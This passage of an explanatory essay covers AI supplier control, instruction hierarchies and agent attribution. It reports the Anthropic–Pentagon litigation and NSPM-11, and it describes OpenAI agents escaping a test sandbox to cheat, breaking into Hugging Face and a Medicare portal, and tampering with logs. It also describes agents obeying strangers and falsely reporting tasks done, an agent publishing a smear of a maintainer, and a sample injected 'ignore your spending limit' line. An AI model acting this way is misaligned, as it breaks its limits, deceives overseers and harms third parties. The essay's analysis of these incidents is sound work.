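The deployer gives the system its orders and configures it, for example by choosing which data it can read and how much it may spend. The contract is the deployer's main protection against the supplier, since it can require the supplier to give notice before changing or withdrawing the model.

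How much control the supplier keeps depends largely on where the model runs. Judge Rita Lin described one example in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The case concerned Anthropic's model Claude, which the company sells to the public and supplies to national security agencies in a version called Claude Gov.

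| Supplier's means of control | Claude as a commercial service | Claude Gov on Pentagon systems |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains the model | Anthropic trains the model |
| Usage terms | The full list of restrictions | Fewer restrictions, which Anthropic has no technical way to enforce |
| Safeguards | Detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene | Record risk scores that Anthropic can't see, and can't intervene |
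| Updates | Anthropic can replace the model | The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before use |
| Suspension | Anthropic can close an account | Anthropic can't shut down a deployed model |

The fictional battery depends on its supplier as a commercial customer does. The Pentagon is more independent, because Anthropic delivers a finished model and can't see what soldiers ask it. After delivery, Anthropic's influence comes from how it trained the model, its contract terms and whether it chooses to supply the next version.

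### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to 200 million dollars. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and to analyse foreign intelligence, but always prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

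In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow every lawful use. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed his department to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services.

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very serious. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI allows things that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

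Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. As Judge Lin later noted, the two threats contradict each other, because one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential.

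Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the US military could do any business with Anthropic. The Pentagon would have up to six months to replace Claude.

The formal designation followed on 3 March, under two statutes. It relied on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who had also been negotiating the contract. The next morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they never reached a deal.

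The Pentagon kept using Claude during this time. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that Anthropic's models supported US operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

### Two courts, two statutes

On 9 March, Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, one for each statute. In California, Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions later that month, and on 27 August ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims.

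Section 3252, the statute before her, defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. She held that this covers secret acts such as planting malicious code, not an open disagreement about contract terms. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic showed that it had no access to deployed models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

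Lin also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising the government in public. The Pentagon had also broken its own procedure, which requires the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk. Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic, had done it instead. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic, so it didn't defend the order.

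On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act covers a risk from "any person", so the majority didn't require a hostile motive. The majority reasoned that the way Anthropic trained Claude could limit military operations even if the company had no access to the model afterwards. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought this statute also required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

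According to Steptoe, the majority relied on two incidents. In one, Claude wouldn't answer questions from researchers at a government agency. In the other, Anthropic said that a possible military operation would violate its terms. The Pentagon feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation.

Both incidents look less serious in Lin's ruling. In her account, one involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve the refusals. In the other, an unnamed Anthropic executive questioned a use of Claude, but the company did nothing to stop it, and Amodei told the Pentagon that he had no objection. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the majority also gave weight to Anthropic's theoretical ability to send updates.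 That ability would give Anthropic limited control if the Pentagon tests every new model before using it.

The different statutes don't fully explain the different results. Both courts worked from much the same record, but Lin concluded that the government was retaliating against Anthropic's speech, while the D.C. Circuit found that it was responding to the company's refusal of a contract term. Only the first motive would violate the company's right to free speech.

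The two rulings currently leave Anthropic with a partial victory. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reports that Lin's permanent injunction against the first designation stands, but the second designation remains in force, so the Pentagon can still exclude Claude from its contracts and subcontracts. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The court does not appear to have published a decision on the request by early December.

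### The case for each side

The government argues that voters choose a president, who appoints the people in charge of the military, while nobody elected Amodei. It says a software company shouldn't be able to prevent a use of force that Congress permits and a commander orders. Thayer (2026) wrote *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders then can't be sure what they can rely on.

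Time pressure strengthens this argument. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of their restrictions. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any wider role in approving operations. But even a procedure for exceptions would be useless to an air-defence crew with a few seconds to act, and an army can't plan a war that depends on whether a supplier will respond.

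Anthropic argues that a maker knows how its product fails and may refuse to sell it for work it can't do safely. An aircraft manufacturer, for example, sets a maximum speed and doesn't have to certify the plane for a higher one just because an air force asks. The restriction on autonomous warfare also didn't end any publicly known Pentagon use, since the Congressional Research Service knew of no frontier model inside an autonomous weapon in March 2026.

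The judges who favoured the government gave this argument some support. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "black box". They took these concerns as a reason for the Pentagon to distrust the supplier, but they are at least as good a reason for the supplier to keep the model out of weapons that fire without a person's approval.

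The argument from fitness works less well for mass surveillance. Claude might collect too much, but Anthropic's main objection was that such surveillance threatens democracy even when it is legal. That is a political judgment, in which the company has no special expertise. The government's answer also has a weakness, because "any lawful use" lets its own lawyers decide what is lawful, often in secret. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's warning about AI-enabled coups applies to both sides. A president with fully obedient systems would face fewer refusals, but a company that could switch off an army would also have a dangerous amount of power.

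The positions are closer than the rhetoric suggests. Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes, and Thayer agrees that a company may decline to sell. The difficult case is a sale with conditions. If the buyer knows the conditions beforehand and has other suppliers, it can turn down the deal, so there is little reason to punish the seller. Once soldiers depend on the system, a new condition or a sudden withdrawal could get them killed, so the government has a much stronger claim to the last word.

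The two sides also dispute what the conditions were. According to Freedom Bunker, Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms prohibit using Claude to manage battles or develop weapons. In Lin's account, Anthropic had reduced its demands to two restrictions before the talks failed.

### What NSPM-11 demands of suppliers

Three months after the designation, the White House turned its position into general policy in NSPM-11, the national security memorandum of June 2026. The White House requires national security agencies to ensure "through contractual clauses or other means" that no company or adversary is able to do any of the following to an AI system that American forces depend on:

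- prevent its use;
- disable or degrade it;
- materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

Read literally, the approval requirement might apply only to modifications. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), also applies it to disabling and degrading, so a supplier could do any of the three with prior approval.

A contract can forbid a supplier from switching off a model, but the supplier can still do so if the model runs on its own computers. An army that wants to prevent this needs a copy on machines it controls, as the Pentagon has with Claude Gov. The hypothetical battery's model runs on the supplier's computers, so the battery would have only the contract to protect it, and suing the supplier would be little help during a missile attack.

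It is less clear whether a model that has learned to refuse certain orders also violates the policy. Nobody disables anything when the model refuses, because the supplier decided this months earlier, during training. But the D.C. Circuit treated training as a way for Anthropic to limit operations, and NSPM-11 requires systems to be "steerable", meaning that people can shape their behaviour to pursue given objectives. An agency could cite either the court's view or the NSPM-11 requirement to reject a model that refuses lawful orders.

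The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* points out that a company couldn't withdraw a deployed model on its own, even over safety concerns. Suppose the battery's supplier discovers that the model mistakes descending airliners for bombers. Requiring approval for a fix is sensible, since an untested change could introduce a worse fault. But the memorandum doesn't set a deadline for the government to answer or require it to act on the warning. A contract could do both, for example by requiring the army to respond within a day and to restrict the system in the meantime.

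As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. This includes a company's work as a subcontractor. The agency can terminate for default, meaning the company failed to meet its obligations, or for convenience, which requires no fault. An agency head may grant a waiver of up to one year, for instance for an urgent operation, but must report it to two of the president's senior advisers within 30 days.

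The Council on Foreign Relations summarises this clause as aimed at companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology, and notes that many people see it as a response to the Anthropic dispute. The text is broader, because the policies also require reliable systems and prohibit unlawful surveillance. An agency could in principle drop a supplier whose model keeps failing. A single refusal to accept new terms is probably not a "pattern", though the memorandum doesn't say how many refusals would count as one.

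Having several suppliers would make the problem less serious. The White House blames earlier governments for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and ordered agencies to revise their purchasing within 120 days so they could quickly adopt models from more than one company. If the battery could switch to a second model that the army had already tested, neither supplier would have much of a veto.

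### Whose instructions a model follows

Suppliers also decide in training whose instructions a model should follow when people disagree. OpenAI publishes its rules for this in a document called the Model Spec, which uses the military term "chain of command". The version of December 2025 ranks instructions by their source:

1. **Root rules** come from OpenAI, and nobody else can override them.
2. **System rules** also come from OpenAI, which can vary them between products and users.
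3. **Developer instructions** come from the deployer that builds a product on the model.
4. **User instructions** come from the person who is using that product.
5. **Guidelines** are default habits, such as a style of writing, which deployers and users can change.

Text that the model finds in a web page, an email or tool output has no authority by default. If a vendor's price list contains the sentence "ignore your spending limit", an AI purchasing agent should treat it as information about the price list and continue its task.

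Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should give weight to instructions from three kinds of "principal": Anthropic, deployers (which it calls operators) and users. Claude should treat a deployer roughly like a fairly trusted employer, and follow unusual instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for them. Anthropic usually gets the most trust, but the order isn't strict. For instance, a deployer can restrict what Claude does for users, but can't turn Claude against users' basic interests.

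Under the constitution, Claude should also refuse Anthropic's own requests if they are seriously unethical. It may object openly, but it shouldn't lie or sabotage work to stop Anthropic from correcting it or shutting it down. The constitution covers only the general-access models, so it may not describe how Anthropic trains the versions it makes for the military.

These rankings differ from a real chain of command because they put the supplier at the top, above the customer's most senior officer. A defence minister who uses a product built on such a model has the rank of a user, or at most of a deployer, and can't order it to break the supplier's root rules. Hegseth objected to this kind of arrangement. A supplier can, however, train a different model for a government that asks for one.

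The rankings also depend on how a message reaches the model, because the model can't detect who holds which position. In the invented company, a consultancy set up the purchasing agent and wrote its standing instructions. Those instructions outrank anything the head of purchasing types into the chat window, although she is in charge of the system and the consultancy is only a contractor. The manufacturer can solve this by taking over the standing instructions, but someone has to realise that they matter. If the supervisor and the head of purchasing both write as users, the model has no built-in rule that puts the head of purchasing first.

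Training a model to follow a ranking doesn't guarantee that it will. A secretly trained loyalty could override the published ranking, and ordinary mistakes can too.

### Agents that obey strangers

Natalie Shapira and colleagues studied such mistakes in *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026). They gave AI agents email accounts, access to the chat service Discord, file storage, lasting memory and the ability to run commands on a computer. Each agent had an owner. Over two weeks, 20 researchers interacted with the agents, and some tried to make them misbehave.

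Several agents followed requests from people who weren't their owners. Some disclosed sensitive information or carried out destructive commands, and some accepted a false claim of identity. In several cases, agents reported finishing a task when they hadn't, so an owner who read only the reports would have been misled.

The exploratory study describes selected cases and doesn't measure how often agents obey strangers. Other models or better-configured agents might do better. But the study shows that naming an owner in an agent's instructions isn't enough. An agent has to deal with people who aren't its owner, such as a colleague who wants to arrange a meeting, and many of their requests are reasonable. It therefore has to judge which requests its owner would approve, and a stranger can exploit that judgment.

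The purchasing agent might receive a forged email, apparently from the head of purchasing, asking it to pay a vendor through a new bank account. A good employee would phone her to check, but the manufacturer shouldn't rely on the agent to do so. The manufacturer should configure the payment system to reject new accounts until she confirms them through her own login. This check works even if the agent treats the email as genuine, because the agent can't make the change itself.

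An army has more to lose from the same mistake. If one AI agent in the battery's network accepts target information from a false source and passes it on, the next agent may act on it because it came from another agent in the network. The ranking of instructions would then have failed even though no one at the supplier or in the army had changed it.

### When a supplier cuts off a company

NSPM-11 does not protect commercial customers, and a supplier may withdraw for business reasons alone. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it intended to end access to its models for Cursor, which makes a popular AI tool for programmers. SpaceX, which also owns OpenAI's competitor xAI, had bought Cursor. OpenAI proposed to end access on 12 November, about 11 weeks after the announcement.

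In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI would buy the coding company Windsurf, Windsurf's chief executive said that Anthropic had cut off most of the company's direct access to several Claude models with less than five days' notice. Windsurf had to look for computing capacity elsewhere, and its customers could connect their own Anthropic accounts in the meantime.

Both customers lost access because of a change of owner, or the prospect of one, without having misused a model. The people who relied on the product had no say. A company may reasonably not want to supply a rival, and competition law only sometimes forces it to, but a customer can reasonably expect enough time to switch to another supplier.

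The hypothetical manufacturer would need to negotiate that time before handing over its purchasing. Eleven weeks might be enough to test a second model on old orders and check whether it still requests safety certificates. Five days probably wouldn't be enough, and the factory would then depend on any staff who still knew how to buy brake-pad material themselves.

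## Why is it hard to find out whose system it is?

Before a supplier can cut off a harmful system or its owner can stop it, somebody has to work out whose system it is. In July 2026, AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a US company that hosts AI models and datasets. For about a week, Hugging Face did not know who owned the agents, and the owner did not know that they were its own.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

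Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the break-in on 16 July. By then the company had a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. It largely knew what the intruder had accessed, and it recognised that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack. But it didn't know which AI model the agents ran on, or even whether it was a supplier's model that somebody had tricked into misbehaving or a freely downloadable one. The company reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

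The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing how well its models could hack. The test environment should have kept them off the internet, but they got out to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI was the supplier, deployer and owner, so it didn't need anyone's permission to read the agents' records. Even so, OpenAI didn't connect the agents with the break-in until 20 July, according to its August technical report.

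| Date | What Hugging Face knew | What OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Nothing, as the break-in had not begun | Staff traced odd network activity to a hacking test and decided not to stop it |
| 5 July | Nothing, as the break-in had not begun | Staff found that agents had taken over an internal server, which they shut down; hacking tests resumed two days later |
| 11–16 July | It detected an AI intruder, stopped it and announced the break-in | Nothing about the break-in until the announcement |
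| 17 July | A customer, OpenAI, was worried about its data | Hugging Face had suffered a break-in that might affect OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | No owner yet | Agents were misbehaving inside OpenAI's own network, with no apparent link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI held login credentials that the intruder had stolen | Its agents were probably the intruder |

OpenAI, as a customer, asked the victim whether it was affected by an attack that OpenAI's own agents had carried out. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this enquiry to 16 July, a day earlier than the company's report does.

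OpenAI's staff saw some of the evidence weeks before the Hugging Face breach but treated it as an internal network problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Even on 19 July, nobody at OpenAI was looking for an outside victim.

Hugging Face couldn't tell from the traffic it received who owned the agents, because they worked through other people's accounts and public web services. The one clue was the name of an OpenAI server in Hugging Face's evidence, which the company reported to OpenAI on 20 July. But a server's name is weak evidence by itself, since a criminal who had broken into OpenAI would have left the same trace. Only by comparing their evidence could the two companies become much more certain. They found that they held the same stolen credentials and had both come across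 the same outside account, which the agents had used for storage.

Motive didn't help much either. Investigators usually ask who stood to gain, but here no person wanted the break-in. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a timeline in which Hugging Face concludes that the agents were trying to cheat on their test. An investigator who had guessed this could have narrowed the search to organisations that use the test, but not to a single one.

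Outsiders needed access to OpenAI to understand what had happened. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt, from the safety group Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's premises for six days. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments had used an unauthorised message board. The agents also tried to tamper with logs, which are the main evidence of whose agent did what.

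### The Medicare portal

Hugging Face knew that it had an intruder, but Services Australia, which runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, didn't learn of its own for almost three months. In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into Services Australia's Medicare statistics portal and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

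Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents released in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed the break-in. By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident, which it found while reviewing billions of old test and training runs. OpenAI told the agency on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in and 29 days after recording it. It emailed an address for tip-offs from the public, and agency staff first saw the message the next afternoon. They confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident on 19 September.

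Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government would also investigate why its own systems had missed the breach. At a hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised. He said the company had wanted more facts before contacting anyone, but now thought it better to warn people with partial information. He agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

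A victim may depend entirely on the system's owner to come forward, and owners don't always do so promptly. Fortune (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over a wiki site to swap tips on cheating in tests. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports that the company discussed this in public only after Reuters had reported it, and then conceded that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

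Even an owner willing to cooperate has to investigate to find out what its agents did. A week before the Australian hearing, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records. By the time of the hearing, it had notified more than 100 organisations around the world.

### The attack on a Matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh knew which AI agent had harmed him but not whose it was. Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a free and widely used program for drawing charts. He rejected a code change from an agent using the name MJ Rathbun because the project wanted a human who understood each change to vouch for it. The agent then published a blog post that accused him by name of prejudice and of protecting his own position.

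Shambaugh says the agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own computers, so no company was in charge of the agent. It had its own account on GitHub, the site where Matplotlib's developers work. GitHub's terms require a human to take responsibility for an automated account, but opening one requires only an email address.

About a week later, someone wrote to Shambaugh anonymously, claiming to be the agent's deployer. The person said the agent was a social experiment, nobody had told it to attack him, and nobody had read the post before it went out. Outsiders can't check any of this. The person had also switched the agent between models from several suppliers, so that no single supplier could see everything it did.

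### Evidence split between victim and supplier

In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) use the term "agent attribution" for the missing step of linking an agent's action to whoever deployed it. They argue that this is difficult because the victim and the supplier each hold half of the evidence, not because agents are inherently more anonymous than people.

Suppose the invented manufacturer's purchasing agent checks a small toolmaker's prices thousands of times an hour, until her website crashes. Her records show the time of each request and the internet address it came from, which belongs to a large cloud company. The cloud company knows who rents the machine but will rarely tell a stranger without a court order. The AI supplier logs every request to its model, with the time and the account, but it doesn't see the agent's visits to her website or the crash, so it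 has no reason to look. The toolmaker doesn't know which supplier to ask. Even if she guessed correctly, the supplier's staff would still have to find one session among the many running at that moment.

Chocron and colleagues propose a way for the two sides to match their records. Without such a method, they depend on luck, as Hugging Face and OpenAI did when one company happened to ask the other to replace some credentials.

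Someone who identifies a model's supplier may still not know who is running it. OpenAI describes a case in which Irregular, a security firm that tests OpenAI's models, was running an exercise that should have been cut off from the internet, but a configuration mistake let the models reach it. A website owner who correctly recognised an OpenAI model would still not have known that another company was running it.

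### Models on private hardware

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the trained model. Anyone with suitable computers can download it and run it at home or in a rented data centre, so no supplier has a log of its use. Chocron and colleagues therefore leave agents run this way out of their scheme.

They reply that the most capable agents, including malicious ones, mostly use hosted models. One of their examples is a suspected Chinese state group that used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage against roughly thirty targets. The examples show that some serious attackers use hosted models, but not how many run models privately, because suppliers can report only the misuse that passes through their own systems.

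Private hardware also has good uses. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the break-in with hosted models, the suppliers' safeguards couldn't distinguish them from attackers and blocked them. They ran an open-weight model on their own machines instead, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. A government ban on private models would have removed that option.

Armies have even stronger reasons to keep a supplier from seeing how they use its model. Anthropic can't see what soldiers ask of Claude on the Pentagon's systems, so if a model used this way harmed someone abroad, only the Pentagon would have the records.

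### Agents that start other agents

*How to Count AIs*, a law article from March 2026, begins with an invented story. In 2030 a man lets an AI system improve his slow internet connection. The system makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of small agents to look at nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives, because his home has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to owning the one that approved the connection.

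Each step away from the first instruction can involve another company and another account. The purchasing agent in the invented factory directs an agent that books freight. If the freight agent hires a haulier's agent, which then floods a port's booking system with false reservations, the port's records lead to the haulier. The haulier can truthfully reply that the order came from outside. An investigator can trace the order back to the manufacturer only if every company in the chain has kept its records, including those of agents that ran for a few seconds.

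### Stolen and shared accounts

Investigators who trace harm to an account may blame the person who opened it, even if that person had nothing to do with the harm. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used passwords and access keys that other people had accidentally left exposed on the internet. They also sent some of their traffic through an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal.

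Even when nobody has stolen a login, an account may not show which agent acted or who owns it. OpenAI had given many of its agents the same login for an internal server, so the login didn't show which agent had done what. In the invented company, the consultancy that set up the purchasing agent holds the account with the AI supplier. The toolmaker whose website crashed might get a court order and the supplier's cooperation, but receive only the consultancy's name. It would still have to trace the owner through the consultancy.

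### Companies with hidden owners

The name on an account may also belong to a shell company, which exists legally but does no real business. In Delaware, a founder can form a limited liability company (LLC) without telling the state who owns it. The public filing names the company and a registered agent, a person or firm that accepts legal papers for the company and often for thousands of others.

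Congress tried to end this secrecy in 2021 with the Corporate Transparency Act. From January 2024 it required most small companies, more than 30 million, to tell the Treasury who their beneficial owners were. A beneficial owner is a person who holds at least a quarter of a company or has substantial control over it, even if someone else's name is on the papers. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States. Now only foreign companies that register to do business there have to report, and they don't have to name owners who are American.

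A federal appeals court upheld the act in December 2025, so a later government could restore the duty by regulation. Until it does, an investigator who traces an agent to a Delaware LLC can't look up the owner in the federal register. Banks still have to ask who owns a company when it opens an account, so payments to the AI supplier may lead to a person. However, the investigator needs legal authority to see the bank's file. Britain has had a public register of the people who control companies since 2016.

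A company might even have no owner to find. In articles from 2014 onwards, the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that American law already allows this. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member (the legal term for an LLC's owner). She signs an operating agreement under which a particular piece of software determines the company's actions, then withdraws. If the company survives her departure, the software controls a legal entity that has no human members but can hold money, rent computers and sign contracts.

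The last step is the weak one, because under a model statute that many states follow, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without a member. Bayern replies that the operating agreement can override this default rule, or that two such companies could each become the other's only member. The lawyer Matthew Scherer has disputed Bayern's reading of the statutes, and no court seems to have ruled on it. A judge in a real case would have good reason to look for the person who set up the company. For now, a shell company with a hidden human owner is a much more likely obstacle, because it is cheap and clearly legal.

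### Thin and thick identity

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of identity for AI agents. Thin identity ties each action to a human principal, the person or company on whose behalf the agent acts. It resembles the rules that make banks check who their customers are. Thick identity distinguishes the agents from one another as lasting units, each with coherent goals.

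The causes described so far are all obstacles to thin identity, which Arbel and colleagues think is necessary but not enough. They argue that agents already make many decisions no human reviews, so punishing the owner will sometimes fail to prevent the harm. They think the law should also be able to penalize the agent itself, for example by taking away money it needs for its goals. The law could do this without taking a view on whether AI systems have feelings. But a penalty won't deter an agent if it falls on a different one, and it's unclear whether the seventeen copies in the story are one agent or seventeen.

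The proposed remedy is a new legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp. AI systems would run it, and the law would require identifiable humans to own it. It could own property, make contracts and be sued. Every official act would have to carry a secure digital certificate unique to that A-corp. The owners would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass on limited permissions to other agents, such as permission to order steel but not to borrow money.

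A-corps would provide thin identity directly, because a certificate can be traced to an A-corp and the A-corp to its owners. Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to develop by itself. An agent needs money and computing power for almost any goal, so an AI manager would share control only with agents that have the same goals, and would avoid causing harm for which the A-corp must pay damages. A-corps that chose badly would run out of resources, and over time the survivors would act like single agents with stable goals.

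The scheme suits contracts better than break-ins, because a vendor can refuse an order that comes without a certificate. An agent that breaks into a server doesn't need the victim's consent, so it would have no reason to show one. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary adoption would be insufficient and discuss legal mandates, but a mandate is hard to enforce against somebody running a downloaded model on a private computer. A rich owner could also pay a poor person to appear on the register instead. The prediction about thick identity is untested economic theory, and it assumes that agents will plan for a company's long-term health. The part about human owners doesn't depend on that assumption, and a government could adopt it without the rest.

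### Unmarked drones

Soldiers normally wear uniforms and military aircraft carry national markings, partly so that others can tell whose they are. A drone can fly without markings and destroy itself on impact. Its wreckage may show who made the parts but not who used it, because armies buy, copy and capture each other's weapons. Russia, for example, attacks Ukraine with Iranian-designed drones.

A government that wants to deny an attack can also act through a proxy, an armed group it supports. Investigators then have to find out who built the weapon, who launched it and who gave the order, and these may be three different parties.

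On 14 September 2019, drones and cruise missiles hit two Saudi oil facilities, at Abqaiq and Khurais, and briefly cut the country's oil production by about half. The Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls much of Yemen, claimed the attack within hours. The United States blamed Iran the same day, and Saudi Arabia later displayed the wreckage. Iran denied involvement.

In December 2019 the UN secretary-general reported that his staff couldn't yet confirm that the weapons were Iranian. In January a UN panel of experts concluded that the Houthis hadn't launched the attack, because the weapons probably lacked the range to come from Yemen and had approached from the north. The panel didn't establish who had launched them. In June 2020, nine months after the attack, the secretary-general reported that the cruise missiles were of Iranian origin. This supported the American account, but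 nobody has publicly proved where the weapons were launched or who ordered the attack.

The Abqaiq drones followed routes that people had programmed, so they were simpler than the AI-guided drones that armies are now developing. More autonomy would remove further clues. Others can sometimes trace the radio signal that a pilot uses to steer a drone, but a drone that navigates by itself can fly without such a signal. If the drone also picks its own target, a government identified as its owner can still claim that it never meant to hit that building. The evidence needed to check this claim may have been destroyed with the drone's computer.

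### When an attack counts as a state's act

A state is responsible for its own army's drone attacks, but if another group launched the drone, an accuser has to prove more. Under Article 8 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, the state is responsible if the group acted on its instructions or under its direction or control. Under Article 11, the state is also responsible if it later adopts the act as its own. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) found in 1980 that Iran had done this when it endorsed militant students' occupation of the US embassy in Tehran.

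Supporting an armed group doesn't by itself make a state legally responsible for the group's acts. In 1986 the ICJ found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but it didn't treat their abuses as American acts. That would have required the United States to have "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses happened. In 1999 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test, requiring only overall control of an organised armed group, but the ICJ kept its stricter test in 2007.

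Under the strict test, supplying a militia with a hundred autonomous drones doesn't by itself make a government responsible for the militia's attacks, though the delivery may break other rules. The case against the government is much stronger if its officers also chose the targets and loaded them into the drones, so that the militia only pressed a button. An accuser would need the targeting files to prove this, but the government has them.

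Courts may not accept matching serial numbers as proof of who was responsible for an attack. In 1988 a mine damaged the American frigate *Samuel B. Roberts* in the Persian Gulf. Other mines from the same area had serial numbers that matched Iranian ones. In 2003 the International Court of Justice called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive" and didn't hold Iran responsible for the mine. A serial number on a drone's engine could fail in court for the same reason. Governments seldom wait for a court, though. The United States imposed sanctions on Iran's central bank six days after the attack on Abqaiq.

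### Are human attackers just as hard to identify?

Sceptics can point out that these problems predate AI. Human hackers also use stolen accounts, rented servers and shell companies, and states denied attacks long before they had drones. Chocron and colleagues largely agree, accepting that human attackers create the same difficulty and that existing methods of investigation are good enough for a single incident.

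The objection is mostly right about deliberate attacks. A careful criminal who runs a private model through stolen accounts is hard to find because he is careful, and he would also be hard to find if he typed every command himself. An agent on a hosted model may be easier to trace than a person, since the supplier's log can contain each step and the reasoning behind it.

Accidental break-ins can be harder to trace because even the system's owner may not know about them. A person who breaks into a server knows who did it, and may confess, boast or confide in a friend who goes to the police. In the Hugging Face case nobody knew whose system was responsible, including its owner, OpenAI, which was asking the victim for information. Police have long experience of looking for people with something to hide, but that experience is less useful when the owner doesn't know its system was involved.

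The other difference is the number of incidents. Each investigation takes experts, legal requests and weeks of work, while one deployer can run hundreds of agents at once. Chocron and colleagues compare this with reports of software flaws, which rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. The US agency that analyses those reports processed 45% more in 2025 than in any earlier year and still fell further behind. This is only an analogy, because nobody has counted how many agent incidents are still waiting to be traced to an owner. But a shortage of investigators would hurt the victims of small harms first. The police will investigate a break-in at Hugging Face, and a prime minister can call OpenAI, but a toolmaker whose website crashed for an afternoon will probably never learn whose agent did it.

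## How can a system be tied to a responsible person?

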